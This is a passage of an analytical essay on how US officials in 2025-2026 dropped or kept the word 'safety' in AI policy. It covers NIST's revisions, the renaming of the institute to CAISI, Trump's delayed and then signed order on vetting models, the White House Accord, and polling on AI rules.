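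This agreement shows the conflation more clearly than any other official document from the period. Fairness is a subject of AI ethics, tracing and labelling content mostly helps trust and safety teams, and "AI safety" could refer to risks as different as slurs and smallpox. NIST deleted all of these terms in one revision and put ideological bias in their place. Biometric Update, a trade publication, traces the change to the order Trump signed in January 2025, which objected to "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas" in AI. The phrase about competitiveness shows that officials had a second motive, but it doesn't explain why they singled out fairness and labelling.

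The agreement described what partners should contribute but didn't tell the institute to stop testing whether models could help with weapons. A member who knew how to run such tests could still offer that work under a different description.

Outside groups were also searching the institute for evidence of speech policing. On 7 March 2025, Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal organisation, sent NIST a Freedom of Information Act request for all communications between the institute's staff and any consortium member that contained certain terms, the first of which was "misinformation". Jim Jordan's committee had looked for the same sort of message between officials and social media companies. The request shows what the group suspected, but it isn't evidence that the suspicion was correct.

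### Lutnick renames the institute

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had long passed off "censorship and regulations" as national security, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

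Lutnick gave no example of anything the institute had censored. He accused people of hiding censorship behind national security, then gave the renamed centre national security duties. Carvao (2025), in a Harvard Kennedy School comment, called the language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick promised both to hold AI to national security standards and to free innovators from them.

The centre would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of their models, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also examine foreign AI systems for hidden malicious behaviour and resist burdensome regulation by other governments. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which Chris MacKenzie wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described this as the institute's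 core mission continuing under a new name. The group wanted to keep the centre and so had reason to describe the change favourably, but the centre's planned duties mostly support that description.

Lutnick's list omits one part of catastrophic-risk work, the danger that people could lose control of an American AI system. Officials can also cite the word "demonstrable" to leave out anything that hasn't happened yet. For researchers worried about bioweapons, the June 2025 change was only a new name, but those worried about loss of control may no longer have a place in the government's plans.

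At his confirmation hearing that winter, Lutnick had said that NIST had "some of the greatest scientists in the world" and that they understood AI, Fortune reported, so contempt for the testers doesn't explain the change. In his June statement, he blamed censorship and regulation in a single phrase. This supports two explanations, that he conflated safety with censorship and that he disliked rules in general, but doesn't show which mattered more to him.

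The consortium kept "Safety" in its name for almost another year, until NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium on 29 May 2026. According to The National (2026), the agency said the new name reflected "newly expanded goals", including the adoption of AI, and that the change would help carry out Trump's AI plan. The reported reasons don't include censorship. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six new task groups. One covers the bias and limitations of generative tools and another covers chemical and biological security, so the consortium kept a subject from AI ethics and one from catastrophic-risk work. FedScoop also found it hard to tell what the roughly 280 members had done since 2024, because NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings or results.

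### The order "doomers wanted"

Four days after that renaming, Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government examine their most powerful models before release. He had nearly signed it in May.

The idea of vetting new models followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was too good at finding software flaws for general release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing head of the Federal Reserve, called in the chief executives of Wall Street firms to warn them, according to WTOP News' *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). White House officials then briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the plans. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, citing The New York Times, reports that some officials wanted the government to see models first but not be able to block them.

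Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, with technology executives around him. Between the previous night and that morning, he spoke with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk and David Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar but still advised him. Trump called off the ceremony hours before it was to start. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". The source also said that Sacks "hated it" too, and that the order was unnecessary and "just something doomers wanted". *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the last phrase to Sacks, but Axios didn't identify the speaker.

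Trump told reporters that he disliked certain aspects of the order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. A source in the technology industry objected that the order gave a leading role to the Treasury, which had no obvious expertise in software flaws.

None of these people mentioned censorship or woke AI. One did use the "doomer" label, but put Trump's dislike of regulation first. The phone calls suggest that lobbying mattered, though Axios doesn't report what Zuckerberg or Musk said, and Musk had supported a much stricter bill in California two years earlier.

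Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences. The government would now get a model for up to 30 days, instead of 90, before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. Some people in the industry had asked for 14. Trump had also added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult.

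Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to qualify. Companies take part voluntarily, and the text rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order uses the word "security" throughout, never "safety". NPR's headline, as published by Prairie Public, was nonetheless *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

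Libertarians worried about how officials would use the new arrangement. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute called it a step in the right direction but feared "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. According to Lennett, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned that such open-ended orders could give officials more control over AI, including "content-related matters". Thierer's warning about a Trump order that avoided the word "safety" is essentially what Sacks predicts of a Democratic AI agency.

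### From voluntary review to secret rules

The first result of the order was GOLD EAGLE, a clearing house through which companies and agencies use AI to find and fix software flaws. The White House launched it on 14 July, according to Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). In August the administration finished the framework for examining models, as a White House official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration kept the framework's contents classified. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relying on an Axios report, says the framework covers only closed models, not those that anyone can download.

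Meanwhile, the government had become much more forceful than the order's text suggests. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes eight weeks of informal pressure without published criteria or deadlines. During that time, export controls kept Anthropic's newest models offline for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a restricted group for two weeks before opening it to everyone else. Lutnick signed the letter imposing the export controls. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, he was "effectively creating a licensing regime". Almost exactly a year earlier, he had promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

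The framework was still secret on 13 October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but she wants the government to publish the thresholds that trigger a review, as it long did for encryption. Exporters could look up the permitted key length, while the government kept its methods of assessment secret. Published thresholds would also reassure people who fear censorship, because a company could show if an official had stopped its model for a reason other than the thresholds.

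The policy that "doomers wanted" was delayed by 12 days in the spring, and its review period was cut by two-thirds. By the summer, the government was exercising more power over new models than either version of the order had provided for.

### Safety under other names

Some of the administration's plans kept catastrophic-risk research but gave it more technical names. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 recommended government investment in "interpretability, control, and robustness", which covers studying a model's internal computations and making sure it follows instructions. Many researchers would call this work the core of AI safety.

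State legislators were less consistent. California's SB 1047 had "Safe and Secure Innovation" in its full title, while its successor, SB 53, became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. But New York's legislators, in a state run by Democrats, had little reason to fear the word, and the RAISE Act became law as the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act.

Brendan Steinhauser's advocacy group for recruiting Republicans is called the Alliance for Secure AI, and another advocacy group, the Secure AI Project, was one of SB 53's sponsors. These names are consistent with "secure" being an easier word to use in Washington than "safety", but the groups may have chosen them for other reasons, and the Center for AI Safety has kept its name.

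On 29 September 2026, two weeks after the Pentagon's campaign against effective altruism, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text. The companies promised to develop AI "safely", to meet to improve "the safety of their systems", and to monitor the "alignment" of their models. Each company is to have internal controls covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports.

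The accord is not legally binding. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* quotes Trump as saying that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarises the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. The signers did acknowledge that it might make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same principles, and that Illinois requires safety audits. Trump apparently did not object to the word "safety" in a promise that companies could enforce on themselves.

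### Comparing the causes

| Case | Reasons on record | Explanation the record supports best |
|---|---|---|
| Vance's speech, February 2025 | Regulation could kill the industry; caution feeds censorship | Opposition to regulation, with the conflation second |
| Research agreement, March 2025 | Less ideological bias; competitiveness | The conflation |
| Institute renamed, June 2025 | "Censorship and regulations" | The conflation and opposition to regulation, about equally |
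| Consortium renamed, May 2026 | Innovation, adoption and Trump's AI plan | Promotion of the industry |
| Order postponed, May 2026 | Dislike of regulation; the lead over China | Opposition to regulation, probably helped by lobbying |

The conflation explains changes in wording much better than decisions about what companies must do. If officials had objected only to what "safety" suggested, calling the same policy "security" should have satisfied them. The May draft was nearly identical to the order Trump signed, so it presumably used the word "security" too, but he still postponed it. He and his advisers disliked the review itself.

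Trump publicly gave competition with China as his reason, and nothing suggests he was insincere. But that reason doesn't explain the details well. If a 90-day review would have set the United States back in the race, a 30-day review does too, though by less, and the government later delayed Anthropic's models without much public worry about China.

The timing of the phone calls and the shorter review show lobbying, but the industry was divided. Many of the companies the government hoped would volunteer their models had planned to send executives to the May signing, and people at the leading laboratories told Axios they were cooperating, partly to avoid something stricter.

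The evidence is weakest for the stock market as a motive. Forlini reports that officials feared a slowdown would hurt share prices, but that report is about the argument of September 2026, and the fear doesn't appear in any of the documents from these five cases. Its absence doesn't prove much, because an official would be unlikely to write it down. In the spring of 2026, financial worries had the opposite effect, since Bessent's fear for the banks was one reason the White House considered reviewing models.

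### What voters say

Most voters don't seem to share Washington's discomfort with the word. In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, asked Americans to choose between two priorities. One was to maintain rules for "AI safety and data security", even if that meant developing AI more slowly. The other was to develop AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Support for the rules was 88 percent among Democrats and 79 percent among Republicans.

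The question mentions the drawback of the rules, which makes the result more convincing than one from a poll that mentions only the benefit of safety. But it pairs safety with data security, so a respondent thinking about stolen passwords would have given the same answer as one thinking about extinction.

Republicans and Democrats also barely differ in their general mood about AI. About half of each group told Pew in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited. But in another Pew survey that year, 54 percent of Republicans and only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. With Trump in office, that gap may reflect views of him as much as views of AI, and it could reverse under a Democratic president.

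According to the newsletter thezvi, polling by David Shor in the autumn of 2026 also found large majorities in both parties for immediate government action on AI, even after the questions mentioned the risk from China, which was Trump's own argument for delay. The newsletter gives neither Shor's exact wording nor separate figures for each party, and Shor works for Democrats, so the size of the Republican majority is uncertain. Forlini also observes that public hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began attacking effective altruists. The Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation were in the news in the same months and probably contributed more to the increase.

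These surveys measure support for a policy, but the word "safety" could still raise or lower that support by a few points. A pollster could measure its effect by asking randomly chosen groups the same question, with "safety" in one version and "security" in another. A third version could add a sentence in which a politician calls the rule woke. The rival polls on SB 1047 can't isolate the word's effect because they differed in far more than one word.

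Voters can also agree with a policy without rewarding the politicians who support it. Shor's respondents rated AI as only middling in importance, about level with crime. A Republican official who dropped the word "safety" from a document in 2025 risked little with voters, and could please Sacks, Lutnick and a president who hated regulation.

The White House has since tried to replace the "AI" in "AI safety" too. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which he called "a fake word". In a poll that Crowell & Moring cites, 53 percent of respondents preferred the old term and 9 percent preferred the new one.
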